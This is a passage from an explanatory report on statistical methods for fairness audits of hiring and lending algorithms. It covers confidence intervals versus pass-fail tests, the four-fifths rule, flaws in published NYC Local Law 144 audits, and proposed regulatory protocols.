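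An interval lets readers apply thresholds other than the auditor's. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the hiring tool's result is inconclusive at a threshold of 0.80, compliant at 0.75 and non-compliant at 0.90. Readers can try any number of thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, because none of these verdicts can be wrong unless the interval misses the true ratio.

The interval also shows the size of the disparity. An employer can see that a tool with an interval from 0.81 to 0.87 has a larger disparity than one with an interval from 0.97 to 1.03, although both comply with the four-fifths rule.

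Another advantage is that a tool does not pass merely because evidence is lacking. With 100 applicants per group, most tools with a true ratio of 0.70 would pass a test that presumes compliance, but almost all of those audits would be inconclusive under the three-outcome rule. However, auditors could get this benefit without publishing intervals, by running one test for compliance and another for non-compliance. The sequential test by Pitsiorlas and colleagues can also end without a verdict.

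Intervals are more useful than verdicts when someone wants to combine audits. Suppose 100 employers use the same vendor's tool, each with 100 applicants per group, and their impact ratios vary around 0.84 only by chance. Almost all of these audits will be inconclusive. But an analyst who has the estimates and intervals can average the logarithms of the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and get a combined interval of about 0.81 to 0.87. The analyst can then conclude that the tool is compliant, which nobody could have concluded from a hundred verdicts of "inconclusive".

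This works only if the tool treats applicants similarly at every employer and the employers do not hide bad results. To keep generic drug companies from hiding bad results, the FDA requires them to submit all their bioequivalence studies of a formulation, including those that failed.

Finally, the two approaches lead to different sample sizes. An auditor who wants to estimate the hiring tool's ratio to within about 10% needs around 900 applicants in each group. This calculation requires a rough idea of the selection rates but no threshold. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of finding the tool compliant with the three-outcome rule needs about 7,900 if the true ratio is 0.84, or about 1,300 if it is 0.90, so planning for power requires a guess at the true ratio. A regulator that intends to reach a verdict still has to make that guess, because a sample that gives a reasonably narrow interval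 may be far too small to settle whether the ratio is above 0.80. The FDA's rule uses an interval, but its 2022 draft still recommends planning studies for at least 80% power.

### What a test keeps

A test commits the auditor to a decision rule with a known error rate before the data arrive. If the auditor publishes only an interval, people can choose how to read it once they know the result. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.90. An employer could point out that most of it is above the threshold, and a rejected applicant could point out that some of it is below.

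An auditor could also choose the confidence level after seeing the data. The 95% interval for this audit is inconclusive, but the 80% interval runs from 0.804 to 0.878, so the auditor could use that one to declare the tool compliant. If auditors did this regularly, they would wrongly clear up to 10%, rather than 2.5%, of tools whose true ratio is just below the threshold.

Both precedents guard against this. In OIML's guide, inspectors typically follow a decision rule that is set and stated beforehand and that takes into account the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA expects companies to specify their statistical model in the study protocol and does not accept adjustments to the main analysis that they make after seeing the data. A regulator of hiring tools could likewise fix the metric, threshold, confidence level and method of calculation before the audit, and still require the auditor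 to publish the interval.

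## What have audits made to satisfy a rule shown in practice?

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of legally required audits because employers must publish the results. Researchers have collected the published audits, and state officials have checked how well the city enforces the law.

### What New York requires

If the hiring tool selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these rates. The groups are based on sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women.

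The employer must post a summary in the employment section of its website, including the number of applicants left out of the calculations because their race or sex is unknown. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that many audits also gave no ratio for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders or for Native Americans and Alaska Natives. The rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

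The 2% exclusion works poorly if it is meant to remove unreliable figures, because reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not on the group's share of the total. In an audit of 400 applicants, the auditor must calculate a ratio for a group of 8. If the tool selects half of that group and half of everyone else, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 2. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor can leave out a group of 1,900, even though a ratio of 0.84 for that group would have an interval of only about 0.80 to 0.89.

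The law sets no minimum ratio, so DCWP, the city agency that wrote the rules, enforces only the duty to audit and publish the results. The city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the laws against discrimination.

### How four-fifths became a pass mark

Readers of an audit still want to know whether a ratio of 0.84 is good or bad. They can easily judge it by the federal four-fifths rule because the rule uses the same measure, but federal agencies wrote the rule for a different purpose.

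The EEOC and three other federal bodies included the rule in their 1978 guidelines. Under those guidelines, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, meaning shown with evidence that it relates to the job. A ratio below 0.80 is therefore a sign that the employer may need such evidence. Gerchick and colleagues quote the EEOC's description of the rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

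The EEOC could not have made it much more than that. In a statement on its 2026 plans, the agency notes that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

As in housing cases, a low ratio can support only the first of three steps in court. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the other two in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). They are whether the practice is job-related and whether the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 can therefore be lawful if it predicts job performance well and no alternative with less impact works as well.

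Raghavan and Kim argue that the rule is a crude test of legal compliance because it flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. They also worry that developers who use it as a target while building a tool can easily game it. For example, a vendor could reach a ratio of 0.80 by choosing male applicants carefully and picking women at random. The selection rates would look acceptable, but the tool would overlook the best-qualified women.

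Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, blame computer scientists for part of the confusion. Researchers turned one piece of US employment law into a formula and named the formula "disparate impact", as if it were the whole legal doctrine. The formula then spread through software for measuring fairness, which people can apply to loans or medical care as easily as to hiring. Watkins and Chen call this "epistemic trespassing", which is when experts make claims in another field without the knowledge to support them.

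Both criticisms concern the choice of ratio and threshold, so reporting an interval would not address them. They would apply even if the auditor knew the true ratio exactly.

### Where the federal guidelines stand

The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a lower priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional.

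The office's main argument is that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so if unequal outcomes alone can make an employer liable, the employer is under pressure to discriminate by choosing people by race to even out its numbers. The office would limit liability to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, with statistics as one kind of evidence.

The opinion acknowledges that the guidelines are still in effect. It binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a new law, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The withdrawal would take effect in January 2027 under the agency's published timetable.

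Even then, disparate impact will remain part of Title VII, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, as the National Law Review points out. Employers would lose the standard method for defending a tool with an adverse impact. Some states are also adding their own rules. In Illinois, amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

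Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An impact ratio does not show whether a tool does this, and New York's audits do not have to address it.

New York's law does not depend on the four-fifths rule, so auditors and readers will probably keep using 0.80 out of habit. But the city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1 report, an annual count of large companies' workers. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). The city's rules refer to the categories that employers are "required" to report to the EEOC. Read literally, that wording may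 soon cover no categories, and the city might have to write its own list.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had also replaced the first year's audit with the second year's at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position.

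Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so an audit in that 53% may have had only one low ratio. When the researchers counted each breakdown separately, such as one tool's results by race, 23% included a ratio below 0.80. None of the breakdowns by sex alone did. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, the tool favored a group of white applicants over a group of non-white applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

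These results are compatible with an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), which found that 96% of 386 impact ratios from 13 audit reports were above 0.80. The reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being 0.80 or lower, about 70% of reports would contain at least one that low. The real ratios are not independent, so the 70% figure is only illustrative.

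Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance. Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and an auditor compares ten groups of 40 people with one very large group. Each small group has about an 8% chance of a ratio below 0.80, so the chance that at least one group falls below 0.80 is about 55%.

Intervals could expose this problem. If the tool selects 15 of the 40 people in one group, the ratio is 0.75, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 1.12. Because that range includes 1, the result is compatible with equal treatment. Intervals would also make some good results for small groups look less reassuring.

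#### Ratios above one

Under the rules, auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when identifying the highest rate.

This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants, 42% of Black applicants and 4 of the 5 Native Hawaiian applicants. If the auditor compares every group with the Native Hawaiian group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.53. If the auditor decides that five people are too few for a comparison and uses white applicants instead, the ratio is 0.84.

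A regulator could fix this by specifying the comparison group more precisely. Reporting uncertainty intervals would also help, because the interval around 0.53 would be very wide.

#### Audits that "passed"

The law does not require a verdict, but some auditors gave one. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" various standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor reported that a tool had failed in any respect.

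The word "passed" on a published audit therefore gives a reader very little information. The auditor may still fail some employers without the public seeing it, because an employer whose tool does badly might stop using it and would then have no duty to publish the audit.

Other claims were just as hard to justify. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

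Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include verdicts, because job seekers and policymakers may not know how to interpret a table of ratios. But they want published guidelines on how to reach a verdict from the results, similar to the standards that financial auditors follow.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the published ratios cover only those who do. At least some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for a large majority of applicants.

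To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on each ratio. They assumed that all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question. For the lower bound, they supposed that the tool had rejected all of them, and for the upper bound that it had selected all of them. If *x* is the number of applicants with missing information, the bounds on the group's selection rate are:

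selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The researchers then divided both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged.

Suppose the hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, and there are 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 are women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate is 42/120, or 35%. If it selected them, the rate is 62/120, or about 52%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.70 and 1.03, compared with the published 0.84. Even five unknown applicants would lower the bottom of the range to 0.80.

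For a very small group, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. If an audit has 4 known Native American applicants, 2 of whom the tool selected, and 100 applicants of unknown race, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

In the published audits that gave enough information for the calculation, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.80 after accounting for missing data. This figure includes ratios that were already below 0.80, since missing data can only reduce the lower bound.

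Applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to the same group, and Gerchick and colleagues call their bounds "demonstrative". They also tried a milder assumption, that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. In the example, 10 of the 20 would then be women, and the ratio would be between 0.76 and 0.95. Under this assumption, the lower bound was below 0.80 for 28% of the published ratios.

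The 28% is probably closer to the truth than the 70%, but it may still be too pessimistic. A lower bound assumes that the tool rejected every woman who did not state her sex, which would be unlikely for a tool that selects 42% of the others. Neither percentage estimates how many tools violate the four-fifths rule.

#### Why these bounds are not confidence intervals

The ranges that Gerchick and colleagues call "uncertainty bounds" show what the ratio could have been for the people who actually applied, if the auditor had known everyone's race and sex. Unlike a confidence interval, they do not measure sampling error, which is how much the ratio could differ with another batch of applicants.

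The two behave very differently as an audit grows. In this table, there is always one applicant of unknown sex for every five known women.

| Known applicants in each group | Applicants of unknown sex | 95% confidence interval | Missing-data bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.62 to 1.14 | 0.70 to 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.70 to 1.03 |

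With 10,000 applicants in each group, the confidence interval is entirely above 0.80, but the missing data could still put the ratio well below that threshold. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty. An auditor who reported only the confidence interval would seem to have shown that the ratio is above the threshold, so an auditor would need to report both the interval and the range of ratios that the missing data allow, or combine them.

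Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate results separately for applicants with missing information. The auditor may not know these applicants' sex, but usually knows whether the tool selected them. If it selected 9 of the 20 and rejected 11, the auditor can no longer assume 20 rejections when calculating the lower bound. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the range narrows from 0.70–1.03 to 0.76–0.94.

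The men's rate might change, however. If all 11 rejected applicants were women and all 9 selected ones were men, the ratio would be 0.70, as low as before. The best solution is therefore to reduce missing data, perhaps by explaining to applicants why the employer is asking for the information.

### Faults that a narrow interval would hide

Some of the audits had faults that an interval could make worse, by giving an impression of precision.

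In 16% of the audit reports, the auditor used invented test data instead of employers' records. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Auditors used historical data in 75% of the reports, and the researchers could not tell what data the remaining 9% used.

Random scores will almost always look fair, even though they are unrelated to how a tool treats people. If an auditor generates random scores for 10,000 men and 10,000 women and counts how many of each are above the median, the ratio of the two counts will be close to 1, with a 95% interval of about 0.97 to 1.03. This would be an excellent result by the standards of the previous section. The auditor could make the interval as narrow as they liked by generating more scores, but would still learn nothing about the tool.

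#### Whose applicants?

The rules also allow auditors to combine historical data from several employers that use the same tool, which creates a similar problem. An employer can rely on an audit that includes little or no data from its own applicants. Such an audit may be misleading, because employers set different cut-offs and attract different applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

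They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably included some of the same analyses.

Duplicates are a particular problem when combining audits to get a more precise estimate. If four employers publish the same analysis of 2,000 applicants per group, an analyst who treats them as separate audits will count 8,000 per group, and the combined interval will be half as wide as it should be.

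#### The wrong cut-off

An audit can also measure the wrong thing accurately. For tools that score applicants, the rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But few employers interview as many as half of their applicants, and a disparity that is small at the median can be much larger near the top.

Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a normal curve with the same spread, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. With equal numbers of men and women, 54% of men and 46% of women score above the overall median, for an impact ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it will select about 11.7% of men and 8.3% of women, for a ratio of 0.70. A very large audit could report the median-based ratio with an interval from 0.84 to 0.86, which would not include the ratio for the employer's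 interview decisions.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores, keeping in mind the cut-offs employers use. This would require more cooperation from employers, since auditors would need to know each one's cut-off.

### Employers that published nothing

The most basic failure is that few employers seem to have published an audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 13 unique audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for longer, found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An earlier industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, although the law does not cover all such software.

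The law requires a new audit every year for a tool that remains in use, but Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports that employers published in 2023.

It is hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law, because they largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, the city defines this narrowly, to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can avoid the law by deciding that its recruiters give more weight to something else. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that made this decision honestly from one that ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

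If employers with good results are more likely to publish their audits, the published ratios will be better than those of hiring tools in general. Confidence intervals can't correct for this, because more audits from the same kind of employer would only narrow the interval around a figure that is too favorable.

The city has not done much to find the missing audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticized DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's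 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

DCWP had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose that it used AI or did not post an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants most need a regulator's help in these cases, because someone who doesn't know that a tool screened them has no reason to complain about it.

DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts these audits for employers, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) Gerchick and colleagues would go further and require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. If the register were public, researchers would no longer have to search hundreds of websites, and employers could not quietly replace an old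 audit with a better one. The register would still miss employers that had decided the law did not apply to their tools, unless the city also limited their discretion to decide this or inspected employers that had registered nothing.

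## What does each framing require auditors and regulators to decide?

Whoever writes the rules for an audit has to make seven decisions. The framings differ in how many of these the auditor needs before starting.

| Decision | Compliance framing without a test | Testing framing | Estimation framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes | Only for a verdict |
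| Presumption | No, because the observed figure decides | Yes | Only if someone has to act on an inconclusive result |
| Tolerated error | No, although errors still happen | False positive rate | Confidence level |
| Required precision | No | Power to detect a violation of a stated size | Maximum width of the interval |
| Response to an inconclusive result | No, because every audit gives a verdict | The presumption settles it | Only when someone has to act |

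A regulator who asks only for estimates can usually only postpone several of these decisions. Once the auditor publishes an interval, the employer has to decide whether to keep using the tool, and the regulator has to decide whether to investigate.

### Who should decide, and when

The regulator or legislature should choose the metric, threshold, presumption and tolerated error, because these determine how the harm from mistakes is split between employers and applicants. An auditor has no authority to make that trade-off, and the employer often pays the auditor. The regulator should also set the required precision and say what happens after an inconclusive result.

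The auditor's decisions are more technical and include how to calculate the interval, how many applicants are needed for the required precision, and whether the employer's records represent the population specified in the rule.

The regulator and the auditor should both make their decisions before seeing any results, as the FDA expects of drug companies.

A short rule can cover all seven decisions. For example, a regulator could require an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for women among everyone who applied in the past year. The auditor would report a 95% interval, and the employer would have to supply more data if either end was more than 10% away from the estimate. If the interval still contained 0.80 a year later, the tool would count as non-compliant.

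Auditors and regulators also have to decide who runs the tests. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe audits in which the auditor tests the system directly and audits in which the company tests it and the auditor checks the evidence. The researchers, who all list an affiliation with the audit firm BABL AI, base their own procedures on company testing. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be able to judge them impartially, but acknowledge that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping.

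If the company does the testing, it is even more important that the regulator first decides the time period, the comparison group and the confidence level. A company that can choose these has a lot of influence over the result, even if its calculations are correct.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that regulators can go badly wrong if they apply one threshold everywhere to decisions about people spread across a city, such as who gets a loan. Where people live often reveals something about their race or class, and how much it reveals varies from city to city.

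The B-FAIR metric compares pairs of people with similar qualifications. A pair counts against the system if only the person whose neighborhood has more members of the protected group gets the bad outcome. The pair counts more if their qualifications are very similar or their neighborhoods are very different.

Even a perfectly fair system will not score zero on this metric, because the person in the more protected neighborhood will sometimes lose out by chance. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of equally qualified applicants, regardless of where they live. In any pair, the lender has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of rejecting the person from the more protected neighborhood and accepting the other.

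The score then depends on how segregated the city is. If the protected group makes up 80% of one person's neighborhood and 20% of the other's, the difference is 0.6, and the fair lender's average score in a city full of such pairs is 0.6 × 0.21, or about 0.13. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the same lender scores about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, this fair lender would fail in the first city, and a quite unfair one could pass in the second.

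Outcomes can also cluster for legitimate reasons, such as a weak local job market. In some cities, these clusters happen to overlap with the protected group's neighborhoods, which makes a fair system look worse. In others, they overlap with other groups' neighborhoods and hide real unfairness.

#### The six steps

Jafta and colleagues would standardize the procedure instead of the threshold. Their protocol divides the work between the regulator and the auditor:

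1. **Comparability.** The regulator, with help from experts and affected people, declares which qualifications make two people comparable. The protocol removes the part of each qualification that location explains. This makes sense if a credit score penalizes people for living in a poor neighborhood, but not if an insurer charges more in places that flood.
2. **Fair world.** The regulator declares how much outcomes may vary between areas for legitimate reasons.
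3. **Maps.** The auditor estimates each area's share of the protected group and the effect of location on qualifications, without using the outcomes.
4. **Disparity.** The auditor calculates a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each size of disparity is given the data and the model. The score for the verdict is a cautious one, near the bottom 5% of this distribution.
5. **Calibration.** The auditor fits the declared fair world to this city and simulates 499 sets of fair outcomes. If at most about 5% of them score as high as the real system, the auditor flags it.
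6. **Report.** The auditor gives the regulator the verdict, the posterior distribution, the range of scores a fair system would produce, and the declarations from the first two steps.

The protocol combines the estimation and testing framings. The posterior distribution gives the likely size of the disparity, and the calibration converts the posterior into a pass-fail verdict with a controlled false positive rate. The posterior alone would not be enough, because it could lie entirely above zero even for a fair system.

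The researchers give the example of two simulated cities, which they chose to illustrate the problem:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system really fair? | Yes | No |
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Threshold calibrated for this city | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Verdict with a borrowed threshold of 0.0441 | Flagged | Not flagged |

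The borrowed threshold gets both cities wrong. No single threshold could get both right, because the fair system has the higher score.

#### How well calibration works

To measure this more generally, Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, about 500 cities per condition. They set a threshold that 5% of fair systems would exceed in cities where outcomes did not cluster. They then applied it to cities where outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons, and compared it with a threshold calibrated for each city.

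| What the auditor knows about neighborhoods and qualifications | Threshold | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| The true values | Local | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates from the data | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates from the data | Local | 3.4% | 22.4% |

A real auditor has to estimate the true values, so the relevant improvement is from 9.2% to 3.4%. The paper's summary instead highlights a drop from 21.0% to between 3.4% and 6.2%, alongside a smaller fall in detection, from 27.4% to 22.4%. The 21.0% applies to an auditor who knows the true values, and for that auditor detection fell much further, from 68.4% to 43.8%.

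The comparison also somewhat overstates the problem with borrowed thresholds, because the threshold came from cities without clustering. If a regulator set the threshold using a realistic mix of cities, it would flag about 5% of fair systems on average. The errors would still be concentrated in cities with unfavorable geography, and a company in one of them would have good reason to complain.

More data does not solve the problem, because a larger sample makes each city's score more precise without making the cities more alike. For an auditor who knows the true values, the borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair systems in cities of 400 people and still flagged 17.8% in cities of 1,600.

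Local calibration has the opposite weakness. Under the researchers' preferred definition of a fair world, audits of 400 people flagged 5.0% of fair systems, while audits of 1,600 flagged 10.2%. The definition only approximates how fair outcomes cluster, and a larger audit is more likely to detect the difference. A regulator therefore can't assume a definition that works for small audits will work for large ones.

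#### The low detection rate

A detection rate of 22.4% means that a realistic audit misses more than three-quarters of unfair systems. Suppose half of all systems are unfair to the degree simulated. A system that the audit flags then has about an 87% chance of being unfair, while one that it does not flag still has about a 45% chance, only slightly below the 50% chance before the audit. Jafta and colleagues agree that a failure to flag a system is only weak evidence that it is fair.

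This protocol has so little statistical power that it is much better at supporting an accusation than at clearing a company, so a regulator who uses it should not let companies advertise an audit that raised no flag as a pass.

#### A choice that data cannot settle

Detection also depends heavily on the regulator's declaration in step 2. The protocol represents legitimate variation between areas as a smooth surface over a grid, and a finer grid allows more local variation. For an auditor who knows the true values, the results were as follows:

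| Variation that counts as legitimate | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 × 2 grid | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 × 3 grid | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.2% | 14.6% |

The auditor will mistake harmless clusters for discrimination if the regulator allows too little variation, and will dismiss real discrimination as a harmless cluster if the regulator allows too much. More data can show that a grid is too coarse, but not which differences between neighborhoods are legitimate.

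The researchers want the regulator to fix the grid in advance, because someone who could choose it after seeing the results could often choose the verdict too. They also want auditors to report the verdict under slightly coarser and finer grids. This is a good safeguard, but the regulator would face an awkward decision whenever the verdicts disagreed.

#### Does this apply to the hiring tool?

The argument applies less directly to the hiring tool. If the tool treats men and women equally, its true impact ratio is 1 in every city, so the metric has the same baseline everywhere.

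When an auditor compares many groups and reports the lowest ratio, chance alone can push a small group's ratio below 0.80. The 0.80 threshold is therefore stricter for an employer with many small groups than for one with two large ones.

Before setting a threshold, a regulator should work out what a fair system would typically score in each population the rule covers. If these scores are similar, one threshold may be fine. If not, the regulator could specify how to calculate the threshold for each population.

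### From evidence to action

Even a well-calibrated audit does not tell the employer what to do next. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Hairu Fan and Shiyuan Wang try to fill this gap with a rule that gives one of four recommendations:

| Recommendation | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Mitigate | The evidence of a meaningful disparity is strong and reliable, and the group is large enough |
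| Collect data | The disparity may be important, but there is too little evidence |
| Monitor | There is some cause for concern, but not enough to intervene or collect data specifically for this |
| No action | The evidence does not currently support intervening |

The recommendation under the rule depends on the size of the observed gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval and the amount of data on the smaller group. For an observed gap of 8 points, the recommendation might be to fix the tool if each group has 10,000 applicants, but it would probably be to collect more data if each group has only 100.

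Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones in simulations. A false alarm means intervening when the true disparity is too small to justify it, and missed bias means failing to intervene when the disparity is large enough to justify it.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap | 37.38% | 16.05% | 1.195 |
| Use only the interval's precision | 22.70% | 44.83% | 1.624 |
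| Use only a practical threshold | 29.36% | 30.08% | 1.395 |
| Always mitigate | 99.54% | 0.46% | 1.505 |
| Fan and Wang's rule | 3.68% | 4.79% | 0.966 |

Relying only on the interval's precision missed 44.83% of the bias that warranted action, and led to higher losses than acting on the observed gap. The best rule in the table also uses intervals, so this result is not a reason to stop reporting them. Precision shows how well the auditor knows the gap, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

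#### What the costs leave out

Fan and Wang set the weights in their cost function by how bad they consider each kind of mistake, and they treat missed bias as worse than a false alarm. The section on the decision rule, where the paper refers readers for the cost function, does not give the weights. An employer or regulator with different priorities might rank the rules differently.

Caution also appears to be expensive. Fan and Wang's rule makes far fewer errors of both kinds than acting on the observed gap, but its cost is only 19% lower. Even if errors account for the entire cost of acting on the gap, they account for at most about 0.36 of the new rule's cost of 0.966. The rest presumably comes from collecting data and monitoring, so an organization that finds these especially expensive might do better with a simpler rule.

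If the simulation does not count a recommendation to collect more data on a biased system as missed bias, the low rate of 4.79% leaves out the harm that the system does in the meantime.

The rule did poorly when serious bias was rare. Its calibrated version had an average loss of 0.637, about 54% more than the best rule for that setting, because it was too slow to recommend action. An earlier, uncalibrated version had an average loss of 0.527. Both versions still had lower average losses than acting on the observed gap.

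#### Fewer recommendations to mitigate

Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of benchmark datasets. Acting on the observed gap would have meant mitigating in 32 of them, but the rule recommended mitigation in only 8. Of the other 24, it recommended collecting more data in 20 and monitoring in 4.

The drop from 32 to 8 shows how much the choice of rule can matter, but not that the new recommendations were better, because nobody knows which of these systems were really unfair. A company that follows this rule will usually collect data where it would otherwise have fixed its system.

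Fan and Wang let the amount of evidence required depend on context, including the cost of intervening and the harm from waiting. This is reasonable for a company auditing itself voluntarily. But in an audit required by law, the company should not decide how much weight each of these gets. An employer that gave little weight to missed bias and a lot to the price of new software would rarely find enough evidence to act.

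### Certainty, cost and delay

With a simple threshold, employers know in advance what they have to achieve, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. Lam and colleagues argue that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. They want public criteria that let an auditor form an "unambiguous opinion" about whether a system meets each one. They base this on financial auditing, where investors rely on the auditor's opinion without redoing the accounts.

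Simple rules are also easier to enforce. To check an audit that follows the protocol by Jafta and colleagues, a regulator would need statisticians who understand spatial models, and a company could hire its own to dispute the grid. This is a serious concern because New York has struggled to enforce even a law that mostly requires employers to publish a table.

When a sample is so small that selecting one more candidate could change the verdict, the employer has no good reason to expect the same verdict next year. Regulators can get much of the benefit of a simple rule by standardizing the procedure, because companies could then run the same calculation before the audit.

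The bigger danger of reporting uncertainty is that it can become an excuse to wait. Suppose a tool selects 50% of 1,000 men and 38% of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.84. The interval includes the 0.80 threshold, so the result is inconclusive. If the ratio stays the same, the auditor will need about 3,800 applicants in each group before the whole interval is below 0.80.

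If the employer gets 1,000 applicants of each sex per year, collecting enough data will take almost three more years. The delay will harm women who apply during that time, because the tool will select about 340 fewer of them than it would at the men's rate.

If the employer has to stop using the tool in the meantime, the employer bears the burden instead, and may lose a tool that turns out to comply. A compromise would be to let the employer keep using the tool until a fixed deadline, after which an inconclusive result counts as a failure. Very small employers might need an exception, because they may never have enough applicants for a conclusive result.

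The regulator also needs a way to get the missing evidence. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) points out that companies often have no incentive to produce evidence that could reveal harm. It recommends giving regulators the power to make companies generate new evidence about high-risk systems, as well as hand over what they already have. It also recommends shared pools of statistical experts, which could make complicated audits more affordable for small regulators.

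### What official rules and guidance ask for

Outside New York, official bodies differ in how much they ask auditors or companies to report about uncertainty. The clearest request comes from a professional society rather than a law. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that UK regulators adopt a common framework for evaluating AI, with requirements for "uncertainty quantification, subgroup analysis and robustness testing". The society cites live facial recognition, saying that people sometimes make claims about its performance without giving confidence intervals or results for different demographic groups.

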